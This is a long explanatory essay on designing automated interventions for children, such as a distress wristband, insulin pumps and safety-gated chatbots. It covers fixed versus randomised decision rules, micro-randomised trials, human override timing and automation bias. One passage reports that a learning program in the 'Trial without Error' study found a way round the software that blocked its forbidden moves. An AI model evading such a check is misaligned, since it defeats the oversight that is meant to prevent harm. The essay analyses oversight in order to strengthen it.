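A decision rule can be deterministic or stochastic. A deterministic rule always gives the same action for the same input, so a wristband that vibrates at a predicted probability of 0.7 on Monday will also vibrate at 0.7 on Tuesday. A stochastic rule chooses the action at random with set probabilities, so the wristband might vibrate on only 80% of such occasions. A deterministic rule is the better default for a child who cannot object. Randomising makes it easier to find out whether the action helps at all, but it is defensible only where acting and not acting would both be acceptable.

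### Where the randomness comes from

A designer can randomise whether the system acts, using probabilities set in advance. A learning algorithm may also vary its actions to discover which works best, changing the probabilities as results come in. Engineers call this exploration. A language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so two children who type the same message may get different answers even though nobody is running an experiment.

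Randomising whether a device vibrates affects whether a pupil gets help, while random variation in a language model's wording may affect only how the help sounds, unless the model also decides what kind of help to give.

### The case for a fixed rule

A pupil can learn what to expect from a fixed rule. This matters particularly for autistic children, since insistence on sameness is one of the diagnostic features of autism. But the rule is only partly predictable to the pupil, who, unlike an engineer with the log, cannot see the model's output. If the threshold is 0.6, readings of 0.59 and 0.61 feel the same to the pupil, yet the band vibrates at only one of them.

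After an incident, investigators can feed the recorded readings back into a deterministic rule and get the same action. A stochastic rule's decisions can be almost as easy to reconstruct if its designers plan for it. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that Oralytics, a toothbrushing program, saved each action's probability, the code versions and the seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws). Without those records, nobody could tell whether the program had skipped a prompt by chance or because of a bug.

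A fixed rule is also easier to verify. One test per input shows what the program will do, whereas testing a stochastic rule means checking every action it could choose and whether the probabilities are right. Wrong actions are easier to notice under a fixed rule too, because any single choice by a stochastic rule looks plausible. In MiWaves, a trial of a program to reduce cannabis use, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing this on to the algorithm, and one person then received the decision meant for another. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, report that the team fixed the fault within a day, but such a mix-up could easily go unnoticed under a stochastic rule.

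Finally, a fixed rule treats similar cases the same way. If two pupils have the same readings and only one gets a vibration, the other pupil's parents may reasonably ask why. Saying that both had an equal chance is a partial answer when there are hundreds of random draws, because the vibrations even out, but it is a poor one when a single draw decides whether a school sends for help.

### Using chance to find out what works

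A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a program that repeatedly decides, during a person's ordinary day, whether to offer support and what kind, based on their current state. One example is a phone notification that depends on heart rate or reported stress (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*). The classroom wristband would be another example.

Researchers often test such programs in a micro-randomised trial. Instead of assigning each person to a group once, as an ordinary trial does, it randomises at every decision point, so the same person sometimes gets the prompt and sometimes doesn't in similar circumstances. If the same prediction always triggers a vibration, researchers can't tell whether the vibration prevented an episode or none was coming. When vibrations are randomised, researchers can use the readings without one to estimate what would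 have happened anyway.

Suppose the band flags about 20 readings a day, and distress follows 9% of them if it doesn't vibrate. If vibrating halves that risk, a trial that randomised every flagged reading would need about 480 readings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One pupil would take about 50 school days to produce that many. Ten pupils could do it in a week, but the result would be an average that might not apply to any one of them. A real trial would need more readings, because readings taken close together are similar. Over the 50 days of the one-pupil trial, the band would also not vibrate before about 45 episodes that it had correctly predicted.

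Trials with adults already use similar designs. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes Sense2Stop, a study of people giving up smoking. Participants received reminders to do stress-reduction exercises, some when wearable sensors classified them as stressed and some when the sensors did not. The researchers wanted to know whether a reminder at a stressful moment reduced stress over the next hour. A school would need to know something similar about the wristband.

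Gonzalez and colleagues' own trial, LowSalt4Life 2, involves adults with high blood pressure. When participants in one group arrive at a grocery shop or restaurant, the program has an 80% chance of sending them a notification. After two months, half of that group move to a learning algorithm, which counts a notification as successful if the person opens the app within 30 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that opening the app is only a stand-in for choosing less salty food. Someone who has learned to choose well may no longer need the app, and the algorithm would count each notification they ignored as a failure. The wrong measure of success would be more serious for a child. If a wristband's algorithm counted less arm movement as success, it could learn to suppress hand-flapping even if the child felt no better.

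Randomly varying the parts of a program can also show which of them matter. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised therapy skills for five weeks. After each practice, the program randomly chose whether to give AI feedback and whether to ask students to reflect on the whole session or on particular utterances. Feedback combined with reflection on utterances raised students' ratings of how much they had learned by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale, but neither made a clear difference alone. If the program had always given both, the trial could not have separated their effects. However, students rated only 91 of the 171 practices.

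### Two further arguments for chance

Supporters also hope that varied prompts will reduce habituation. This is plausible, since people with Parkinson's disease tend to get used to constant cues. But the benefit probably comes from fewer or more varied prompts, and a fixed rule can provide both, for example by leaving a longer gap between vibrations.

Early errors are a stronger reason to vary the correction. Suppose an algorithm tries vibration three times on a pupil's bad day, and the pupil gets worse each time for some other reason. If the algorithm always picks the action with the best record so far, it will stop using vibration and never collect the evidence that would correct the error. Keeping a 20% chance of vibrating would eventually provide that evidence.

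The same 20% means that a pupil who hates the vibration will still receive about four a day from 20 flagged readings, even when the algorithm's data give good reason to think they are harmful. Gazi and colleagues note that the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away limits exploration. Since a pupil may be unable to opt out, an adult has to watch for signs of refusal and end the experiment if they appear.

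### A rule with probabilities between 0 and 1

Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, set out a way to choose a stochastic rule from trial data. "Distal" means that they judge the rule by a result at the end of the study, such as whether someone has stopped smoking, instead of by what happens just after each prompt. In their simulated example, the chance of a prompt depends on a score *s* for negative mood, which runs from −4 (very good) to 4 (very bad):

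probability of prompting = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ* × *s*))

This is a logistic curve, and *θ* sets how steeply the probability rises. With *θ* at 0.5, the program prompts 12% of the time when *s* is −4, 50% when it is 0 and 88% when it is 4. If *θ* were very large, the curve would be close to a step and the rule would be almost deterministic.

To prevent that, the investigators choose a minimum and a maximum probability and rule out any *θ* that would push the probability outside that range in any possible state. The simulation used 5% and 95%, which limits *θ* to between −0.73 and 0.73. An ethics committee can judge such limits more easily than a statistical penalty, because they set how rarely and how often the program may act.

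Wolf and colleagues point out that, without limits, the best-scoring rule is usually nearly deterministic, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. They give two practical reasons for keeping some randomness. Randomness leaves room for considerations missing from the model, such as side effects, and an occasional prompt at a quiet time may keep people engaged. They did not test either benefit on people.

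Their statistical reason for using a stochastic rule is more solid. To estimate how a new rule would have performed, the method gives extra weight to participants whose prompts matched it. Suppose a fair coin determined each participant's prompts at ten decision points. Only about one participant in 1,024 would have received exactly the prompts that a given deterministic rule prescribes, so nearly all the data would be useless for judging that rule. A stochastic rule is compatible with many sequences of prompts, so more of the data can be used to evaluate it.

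Even so, the estimates become unstable as decisions accumulate. If the new rule prompts with a probability of 90% and the trial used 50%, each prompt multiplies a participant's weight by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten prompts in a row multiply it by 357, so a few people can dominate the result. Wolf and colleagues reduce the problem by blending the new rule with the trial's own probabilities, most heavily at the early decisions. In simulated trials with 100 people and 50 decisions each, intervals meant to contain the best rule 95% of the time did so about 76% of the time without blending and 86% with it. With blending and 1,000 people, they did so 99% of the time. The wristband makes its fiftieth decision within the first hour of school, so researchers who study only a few classrooms could easily be confident in a wrong answer.

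Sometimes a program should not randomise at all. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a participant who is driving. The program then does nothing, regardless of the curve, and that moment does not affect the participant's weight. A wristband could likewise do nothing during an exam, at a road crossing or in the ten minutes after a vibration. A system for children would also need a rule for moments when it must act, such as calling the teacher every time a pupil is banging his head.

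### How Oralytics used chance

Oralytics is one of the best-documented programs of this kind. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the program with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) describes the patients as adults at risk of dental disease. Each used a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. Twice a day, before the patient's usual brushing times, an algorithm decided whether the patient's phone should show a prompt encouraging good brushing.

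The algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling, which makes an action more likely to be chosen the more likely it is to be the better one. Suppose the algorithm estimates that a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 20 seconds. The probability that the prompt helps is about 69%, and the classic version sends it with that probability. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 5 seconds, the probability rises to 98%. Oralytics replaced the classic calculation with a smoother one, so that a repeat of the trial would produce similar probabilities. It updated its estimates every Sunday, using data from all participants.

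The team also kept every probability within a preset range that excluded values near 0 and 1. In the simulations described in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), the range was 10% to 90%. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) gives limits of 20% and 80% for the cannabis trial. *reBandit* (2024) gives the same limits and says they are meant to make later analysis possible. They benefit the researchers and future users more than the participant. The burden on the participant was small, because an adult who faces 140 decisions with a minimum of 20% will get at least 28 prompts on average, or one every two or three days.

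The algorithm did seem to learn something about when prompts help. To check, the researchers built a simulation from the data of 72 participants, removed any benefit of prompting in a particular situation, and reran the trial 500 times. If the real algorithm's conclusions resembled those from the reruns, they were probably due to chance. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when someone had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They seemed useless in the morning for people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third pattern, for poor brushers in the morning, had looked just as convincing as it developed but was probably due to chance. An algorithm can therefore appear to have learned what suits a child when the pattern it found arose by chance.

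Two features of this work would not suit a distress wristband. The simulation assumed that a prompt never makes brushing worse, which is sensible for toothbrushing but not for a vibration that may frighten a child. The real algorithm also learned one rule for everybody. In simulations, this led to slightly longer average brushing than a separate rule for each person (69.7 seconds against 69.4), because there was so little data on each person. A shared rule would do little for a pupil who responds differently from the others, and could harm them.

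Oralytics also had to cope with failures, and the team had prepared three fallbacks.

| Failure | What the program did |
|---|---|
| The phone could not get a new schedule | Used the last schedule stored on the phone |
| The algorithm could not build a schedule | Chose each prompt with a probability of 50% |
| Data were missing or malformed | Stored them but did not learn from them |

Every morning the system prepared a schedule for the full 70 days, so a phone that lost contact still had instructions. This helped most when the algorithm's service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. The fallbacks did not prevent every failure. Another part of the software once timed out while waiting for the schedules and sent some participants blank ones, which staff noticed because so few people had prompts. An engineering fault also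 made the data of seven participants unusable.

Tossing a coin is a reasonable fallback for a toothbrushing reminder, since an extra or missed reminder hurts nobody. If a wristband that decides once a minute whether to vibrate used the same fallback, it would vibrate about 180 times in a school day.

### Why a minimum chance is dangerous on a wristband

The limits that MiWaves used would be just as unsuitable for the band. In the six-hour school day described earlier, the band makes 360 predictions and should vibrate at two of them. Even if the model never made a mistake, a 20% minimum chance of acting would cause about 72 needless vibrations over the 358 calm minutes (0.20 × 358), and an 80% maximum would make the band skip a fifth of the needed ones. The table compares some alternatives. The "imperfect model" in it is the earlier one, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

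| Rule | Right vibrations a day | Wrong vibrations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect model, fixed rule | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| Perfect model, chance always 20% or 80% | 1.6 | 71.6 |
| Imperfect model, chance always 20% or 80% | 1.5 | 82.3 |
| Imperfect model, 80% at flagged readings and never at others | 1.4 | 14.3 |

Lowering the minimum chance of a vibration to 5%, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, would still cause about 18 needless vibrations a day, even with a perfect model. The harm comes from applying a minimum chance to very frequent decisions. The design in the last row of the table avoids this by randomising only at flagged readings. Researchers could then learn whether vibrating helps at those moments, but not whether it would help at others.

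They could narrow the range further by randomising only near the threshold for acting, which was about 9% with the earlier values of 10 units of benefit and 1 of harm. At that probability, vibrating and staying still are equally good on average, so choosing at random doesn't disadvantage the pupil. At 60%, the pupil loses an average of 5.6 units each time the band stays still. The band could randomise when the probability is between 5% and 15%, where the worse choice is less than 1 unit worse on average, and follow a fixed rule everywhere else.

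That calculation assumes that a timely vibration helps, but no study has shown this for autistic pupils. Until one does, nobody knows whether a pupil loses anything when the band doesn't vibrate, provided a teacher is watching as usual. It would therefore be fair for a trial to randomise over a wider range, as long as the pupil tolerates the vibration.

For the same reason, the more serious systems should not withhold help at random when researchers already know it is needed. It is unacceptable to randomly withhold needed insulin or to ignore one in five messages from teenagers who may be suicidal. Researchers can still randomise between two good options, such as two approved insulin algorithms or two tested ways for a counsellor to open a conversation.

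### Does constant feedback create dependence?

A wristband that prompts a pupil every time it predicts distress may make the pupil dependent on it. If the pupil begins the calming routine only when the band buzzes, they may never learn to notice the early signs of distress, and will be worse off when the battery runs out.

Research on how people learn movements has examined a similar problem. In 1984, Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis, which holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice, but learners come to rely on it and pay less attention to their own senses. Carolee Winstein and Schmidt supported this idea in 1990 with a study in which adults practised an arm movement. Those who received feedback after only half of their attempts did better on a later test without feedback than those who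 had received it every time.

Children may need more feedback than adults. In a 2008 study by Katherine Sullivan, Shailesh Kantak and Patricia Burtner, 20 young adults and 20 children practised an arm movement 200 times, with feedback after either every attempt or 62% of them. When later tested without feedback, the adults who had practised with less of it moved more consistently than those who had received it every time, but the children who had practised with less were less accurate and less consistent than their peers. They caught up once the feedback returned. A 2022 meta-analysis by Brad McKay and colleagues did not find conclusive evidence that reducing feedback improves learning in general, so the popular advice to give feedback only sometimes has weak support.

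The feedback in these experiments also described how well people had just moved, whereas a distress prompt from the band is a cue for the pupil to start a routine. A sensible way to test dependence directly would be to switch the band off for planned periods, with the teacher's knowledge, and record whether the pupil still uses the routine. If the pupil copes well, the band could prompt less often over the following weeks. None of this requires withholding prompts at random, and a planned reduction is easier to explain to the pupil.

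### Fixed routes and flexible wording in chatbots

A language model's randomness comes mainly from a setting called temperature. At high temperatures the model often picks less likely words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Even at zero, the same input often doesn't produce the same reply every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can depend on which other users' messages the server is processing. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. The paper cites work in which a model's accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

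This makes a single test answer poor evidence of safety. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a particular message 1% of the time. A tester would need to send the message about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem, but if 10,000 teenagers send it, about 100 will get the dangerous reply. Testing at temperature zero can miss the risk completely, because the dangerous reply is never the most likely one. Joshi and colleagues report that tests based on single, deterministic answers underestimate such rare failures.

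They also argue that deterministic answers are harmful in general, but that does not follow for a child in crisis. Their evidence is a good reason to sample many answers during testing, with the settings and varied phrasings that real users will use. A company can do that and still give a fixed reply when a child's safety is at stake. A flaw in a fixed reply will affect every child who receives it, but people can read and correct the reply in advance.

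Some designers therefore let fixed rules and classifiers choose what kind of help to give, and let the language model only word the reply. Wang, Wang and Li (2026), in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support*, describe a prototype called Anian for people who are pregnant or have recently given birth. It works in this order:

1. Written rules check the message for signs of suicide, self-harm, harm to a baby or others, or loss of control, and rate the risk.
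2. Classifiers label the person's emotions and problems, such as worry or poor sleep, and suggest a route, such as a breathing exercise.
3. If the person spoke instead of typing, another service also rates the risk from the voice. The system keeps the higher of the two ratings.
4. If the risk is moderate or high, the system blocks the language model and shows fixed safety text and a prompt to seek human support. Otherwise the language model may write the reply.

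Anian keeps the higher of its two ratings, so a calm voice cannot cancel alarming words. But it ranks "unknown" below every other rating and allows ordinary chat replies when the combined result is unknown. A person in danger could therefore get such a reply if both checks failed to return a rating. A system for children should treat an unknown risk as a reason for caution and send the message to a person.

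The evidence for Anian is also limited. Its safety rules gave the expected result in all 233 test cases, but the cases were predefined and involved no real users. Even if real messages were just like the test cases, 233 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.3%. The limit for missed emergencies is higher because only some of the cases were emergencies. Wang and colleagues accept that the result does not establish safety in real use.

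Blocking the language model helps only when the rules detect the danger. In the audit of Ash, the chatbot offered crisis resources in nearly every real case that its separate classifier had missed. Designers should therefore let the language model move a conversation to a more cautious route, but never to a less cautious one.

A teenager who sees the same fixed text for the third time may stop reading it. To avoid this, clinicians can write and approve several versions, and the system can pick one at random. Oralytics did something similar with its prompts. After the algorithm decided to send one, another program randomly picked a category and then a message. There were so many messages that people rarely saw the same one twice.

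## Can a person step in before harm is done?

A person can prevent harm only if they notice a wrong action, decide what to do and act before the harm happens. A parent often has time to do this when a pump gives too much insulin, but nobody can stop a walking cue that arrives a fifth of a second after the sensor detects a problem. Experiments with doctors and nurses show that people often accept a machine's mistakes even when they have enough time to step in.

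### Four kinds of override

Approving an action beforehand gives a person the most control, because a rejected action never reaches the child. It works only if the child can safely wait for a decision, and the designer has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Approval also catches only needless actions. A teacher who has to confirm every vibration can reject those the child doesn't need, but gets no request when the model misses an episode.

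Stopping an action partway through can limit the harm but not prevent all of it. For example, a pupil can press a button to cut short a five-second vibration, but will already have felt the start of it.

An action often cannot be undone. Once insulin has been given, a parent can only counteract it with sugar, and calling off the police does not remove the fright. Deleting data is easier to undo. A school can restore a pupil's photographs if the software kept a copy.

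Changing the settings affects what the system does later. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes temporary changes from permanent ones, using an office coffee machine as an example. One person's choice of a stronger cup should not change the next person's coffee. Likewise, if a substitute teacher turns the wristband down for one exam, it should not stay turned down for the rest of the term. But if the class teacher turns it down before every assembly, the permanent setting probably needs to change.

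### The time test

An override prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The table applies this test to three actions. The insulin times are invented, and the police times come from the Baltimore County case.

| Automatic action | Time a person needs | Time available | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait cue delivered within 200 milliseconds | About a second | 0.2 seconds | Stop later cues |
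| Extra insulin delivered over an hour | 16 minutes, if a parent is awake | Up to an hour for delivery, and longer for the full effect | Stop the rest and give sugar |
| Call to the police | 2 minutes for trained reviewers | 6 minutes from the call until an officer arrived | Cancel, if the message reaches everyone involved |

In the insulin example, a pump wrongly delivers 1.2 extra units at a steady rate over an hour. The girl's father needs ten minutes to notice, five to check her blood and one to suspend the pump. By then she has received 0.32 units too much, and he has prevented the other 0.88. If he is asleep and takes 45 minutes, she receives 0.9 units too much. A designer therefore has to apply the test to slow responses as well as typical ones, since parents in the NightWatch home trial did not always respond to a seizure alarm.

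A person can step in before a police call does harm only if the decision to cancel is also passed on fast enough, which did not happen in Baltimore County. Software that holds an alert until the reviewers have finished would avoid that problem, but it would delay the response to a real attack by two minutes.

The gait cue fails the test because no one can veto it. Control has to come from limits set in advance, such as a maximum volume and no cues while the person is sitting. The person also needs an off switch that is easy to use. A small button on a phone screen is little use to someone whose hands shake or to a pupil with poor hand control.

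Watching also becomes less efficient as mistakes get rarer. An early example is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), in which a person blocked dangerous moves by a program learning to play Atari video games. In Pong, a dangerous move was one that steered the paddle into a forbidden part of the screen. The person took 0.8 seconds on average to judge each moment, and the program made a forbidden move about once in 166 moments. Training software to take over the blocking required 120 examples of such moves, so the person had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

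The program later made about one forbidden move in 100,000 moments. If it had made them that rarely from the start, a person would have had to watch non-stop for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. The replacement software was also less reliable in a harder game, Road Runner, where an early version failed after the learning program found a way round it. In a classroom, a teacher who took five seconds to check each of the wristband's 360 daily decisions would still spend half an hour a day on one pupil.

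### Who holds the override?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how different people can intervene in an automated insulin system. Patients, parents and school nurses can reject a suggested dose, do a finger-prick test or switch the automation off. Clinicians change the treatment settings, typically at quarterly reviews, and manufacturers update the software. For a child, the main operator may be a carer with no medical training.

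Each person who could step in has a different limitation. The child feels the effect first but may not understand the danger of stopping the intervention. A parent or teacher knows the child but may be busy, or may value a quiet classroom more than the child does. A clinician understands the treatment but may see the data weeks later. A remote reviewer, such as the staff who read chatbot alerts, may be available all night but sees only a message.

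The pupil, teacher, carer and clinician will sometimes disagree about what a vibrating band should do, so the designer has to settle in advance whose decision counts. A sensible rule depends on what happens if the action stops. Stopping a vibration is nearly always safe, so anyone should be able to stop it. If the pupil wants the band turned off, it should turn off, even if the teacher thinks it helps. Making the vibration stronger should require a carer and a clinician to agree, and the pupil to show no sign of refusal.

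Insulin needs a different rule because stopping it is dangerous. A teenager might be allowed to suspend it for a short time before football but need an adult's agreement for a longer break. If the teenager refuses the pump, the adult can respect that and give injections instead. If a parent wants a higher glucose target at night and the clinician wants a lower one, both targets carry some risk, so the pump could keep the last setting they agreed on until they have talked.

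The reviewer may read a threatening message as a plan for violence while the school counsellor recognises it as a joke. The counsellor can talk to the pupil, which is a good reason to let the counsellor decide. But a counsellor can mistake a real threat for a joke, so the school needs a second trained adult who can give an opinion within minutes.

### When a child cannot say no

For a child who cannot speak, removing the device may be the only way to override it. Gaube and colleagues' insulin example relies on people who can interpret alerts and operate the device, so it does not cover a child who objects only by pulling at it.

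When a wristband detects that it has lost contact with the skin, it would be better for the software to log a possible refusal and stop vibrating. Most software would instead log a fault and prompt someone to put the band back on, which could turn a refusal into a struggle. The teacher can check for another explanation, such as a wet strap or a band that slipped off during painting. If there is none, the teacher should leave the band off and offer it again another day. Repeated removals are a reason to end its use.

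A locking clasp is hard to justify on a device whose vibrations have not been shown to help. The decision is harder for a seizure alarm that might save a child's life, because a child who takes it off loses that protection. If the child hates the band, adults could try a different sensor, such as one under the mattress, before insisting that the child wear it. When a child pulls out an insulin tube, an adult has to restore the insulin promptly, but should still find out whether the tube hurt.

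### Why an easy stop can be dangerous

Herrmann describes truck drivers whose automatic brakes sometimes engage needlessly when a car joins the motorway ahead. Some drivers switch the brake assistant off and forget to switch it back on, so it can't help when a collision threatens. A parent could do the same with a glucose alarm that keeps sounding at dinner.

Making the stop harder to use is a poor solution. People tend to avoid an emergency stop that requires an awkward restart, and work around the system instead. A teacher who cannot silence a band quickly may put it in a drawer, where it cannot help the pupil or record why it is off.

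Herrmann recommends a timed pause, in which one press interrupts the system for a preset period. The system then starts again and signals that it has done so. During the pause it keeps running in the background, and it could even end the pause early if danger develops. Everyone affected should be able to see that the system is paused, including a nurse who starts a shift halfway through. The argument is plausible but rests on examples. Herrmann knows of no complete system designed this way, so the benefits of the design remain untested.

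An insulin pump must also account for what happened during the pause. Suppose a father suspends the pump and injects 2 units by hand. Unless he enters that dose, the pump will underestimate the active insulin by up to 2 units when it resumes, and may give too much. The FDA therefore recommends that a closed-loop device ask about any treatment given by hand before it returns to automatic mode.

Automatic restart is appropriate when the main danger is that protection stays off. It is wrong when a pupil has refused a vibration, because the band would start again 15 minutes later. A pupil's stop should last until an adult has found out what the problem was, although a teacher's pause for an exam can end automatically.

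### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

People who have the time and power to intervene may still fail to do so if they trust the system too much. The FDA warns of automation bias and of complacency, in which users monitor a device less because it seems reliable. It also warns that users may lose awareness of the patient's condition, and that their skills may decline when the machine makes all the decisions.

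Recent experiments in health care have mostly measured automation bias, by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

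In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive chatbot advice that was either correct or contained deliberate errors. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians' diagnoses with and without inaccurate AI advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to judge from records whether children were autistic. Each judged two cases with AI suggestions and two without.

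| Participants | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Physicians with AI training | Correct advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Clinicians in the selective-prediction study | No advice | 63% | 53% |
| Trainees judging autism | Correct advice | 69% | 0% |
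| Fully trained clinicians judging autism | Correct advice | 56% | 67% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. Where the comparison group had correct advice, the difference between groups includes both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. The radiologists also used an unusually misleading system, which they came to trust before it began giving wrong advice 30% of the time. In the autism study, only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so the trainees' 0% is based on very few cases.

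Experience seems to protect people from being misled by false AI advice, although not completely. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, false advice misled medical students most and had no overall misleading effect on doctors with at least 11 years' experience. This is a concern for devices that parents and substitute teachers supervise, since many of them will be closer in experience to the medical students than to the doctors.

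Other studies found smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The experts replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations and improved more often. That percentage includes observations where the AI was right, so it does not show how often the pathologists caught its mistakes.

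Whether a person catches a system's errors also depends on the task and the person's motivation. Nine studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and four did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work than when online workers did tasks in which they had no stake. A teacher who knows a pupil well may therefore catch more errors than a remote reviewer hurrying through hundreds of messages.

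People can distrust bad advice and still follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of them. If a teacher approved the wristband's wrong proposals at the same rate, about nine of the 18 needless vibrations a day would still reach the pupil.

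The design of the override can help reviewers catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, so rejecting an action should take no more steps than accepting it. Herrmann suggests having people decide for themselves before they see the system's answer. For example, a reviewer could read a pupil's message before seeing its risk score.

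The system can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. In the selective-prediction study, this brought accuracy back up to 62%, close to the 63% clinicians achieved alone. But clinicians also missed more conditions, perhaps because they took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. If a pupil's band loses its signal and stays still, a teacher might likewise assume that the pupil is calm.

People can become more complacent as a system gets better. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people using consistently reliable automation noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability noticed about four-fifths. The nurse who no longer turns the oxygen dial can lose awareness in a similar way.

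Some evidence also suggests that people who use AI can lose skill. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Gaube and colleagues, examined doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. Still, a family that has used an automated pump for years would be wise to practise calculating and giving doses by hand before they have to do it in an emergency.

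### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues set out five conditions for effective human oversight, three about monitoring and two about intervention. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a teacher whose class of 25 includes a pupil wearing a wristband.

| Condition | What it means for the teacher |
|---|---|
| The information is available | A receiver shows each vibration and whether the pupil's readings then improved |
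| The overseer can detect it | The signal is noticeable during a noisy lesson |
| The overseer can interpret it | The teacher knows that running can cause a false alarm |
| The overseer is able to act | The teacher has the training and the authority to stop the band |
| The intervention is feasible | One press stops it, without leaving the other pupils |

All of the conditions must be met for a person to step in before harm is done. A teacher with full authority and a good display still cannot help if the display is on a desk at the other end of the room. Adding a second adult does not always solve this. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. A teacher and a classroom assistant could easily do the same, so the school should make one of them responsible for overseeing the system in each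 lesson.

The framework also divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers, such as the teacher, deal with single actions. Systemic overseers look for patterns over days or weeks and can change the model, the settings or the training. A clinician might find, for example, that one pupil's pulse rises after most vibrations, a pattern that a teacher could miss on any one day. Compliance overseers check that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties.

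For a gait cue, oversight has to come mainly from the systemic layer, because the real-time layer is too slow. The same applies to any classroom device that acts faster than the teacher can look up. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can make a person responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A school puts a teacher in that position if it names them as overseer but provides no time, display or stop button. It should then treat the band as unsupervised when deciding what to let the band do.

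## How should such a system be tested?

Testers need to find out whether the model predicts correctly and whether the child is better off when the system acts. Recorded data can test only the predictions, and only until the system starts acting, because its actions change the behaviour it predicts. Careful developers therefore start with simulations, where mistakes hurt nobody, and work in stages towards a randomised trial that compares children who receive the corrective action with children who don't.

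### How a working prompt can look like a false alarm

Suppose a pattern of pulse and sweating turns up 100 times a term in one pupil's readings. In the first term the wristband only records, and distress follows the pattern 70 times. A model trained on that term correctly predicts a 0.7 probability of distress when the pattern appears. The threshold for vibrating is 0.6, so in the second term the band vibrates every time the pattern appears. The calming routine prevents 50 of the 70 episodes that would otherwise have occurred.

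The record for the second term shows 100 vibrations and 20 episodes. Scoring the model on that record would give 80 false alarms, although 50 of those vibrations prevented an episode. If the developer retrains the model on the second term's data, it will predict a 0.2 probability of an episode for the same pattern, so the band won't vibrate and the episodes will return.

| Term | What the band does | Episodes after the pattern | Prediction of a model trained on that term |
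|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records only | 70 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Vibrates | 20 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Stays still | 70 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Vibrates | 20 | 0.2 |

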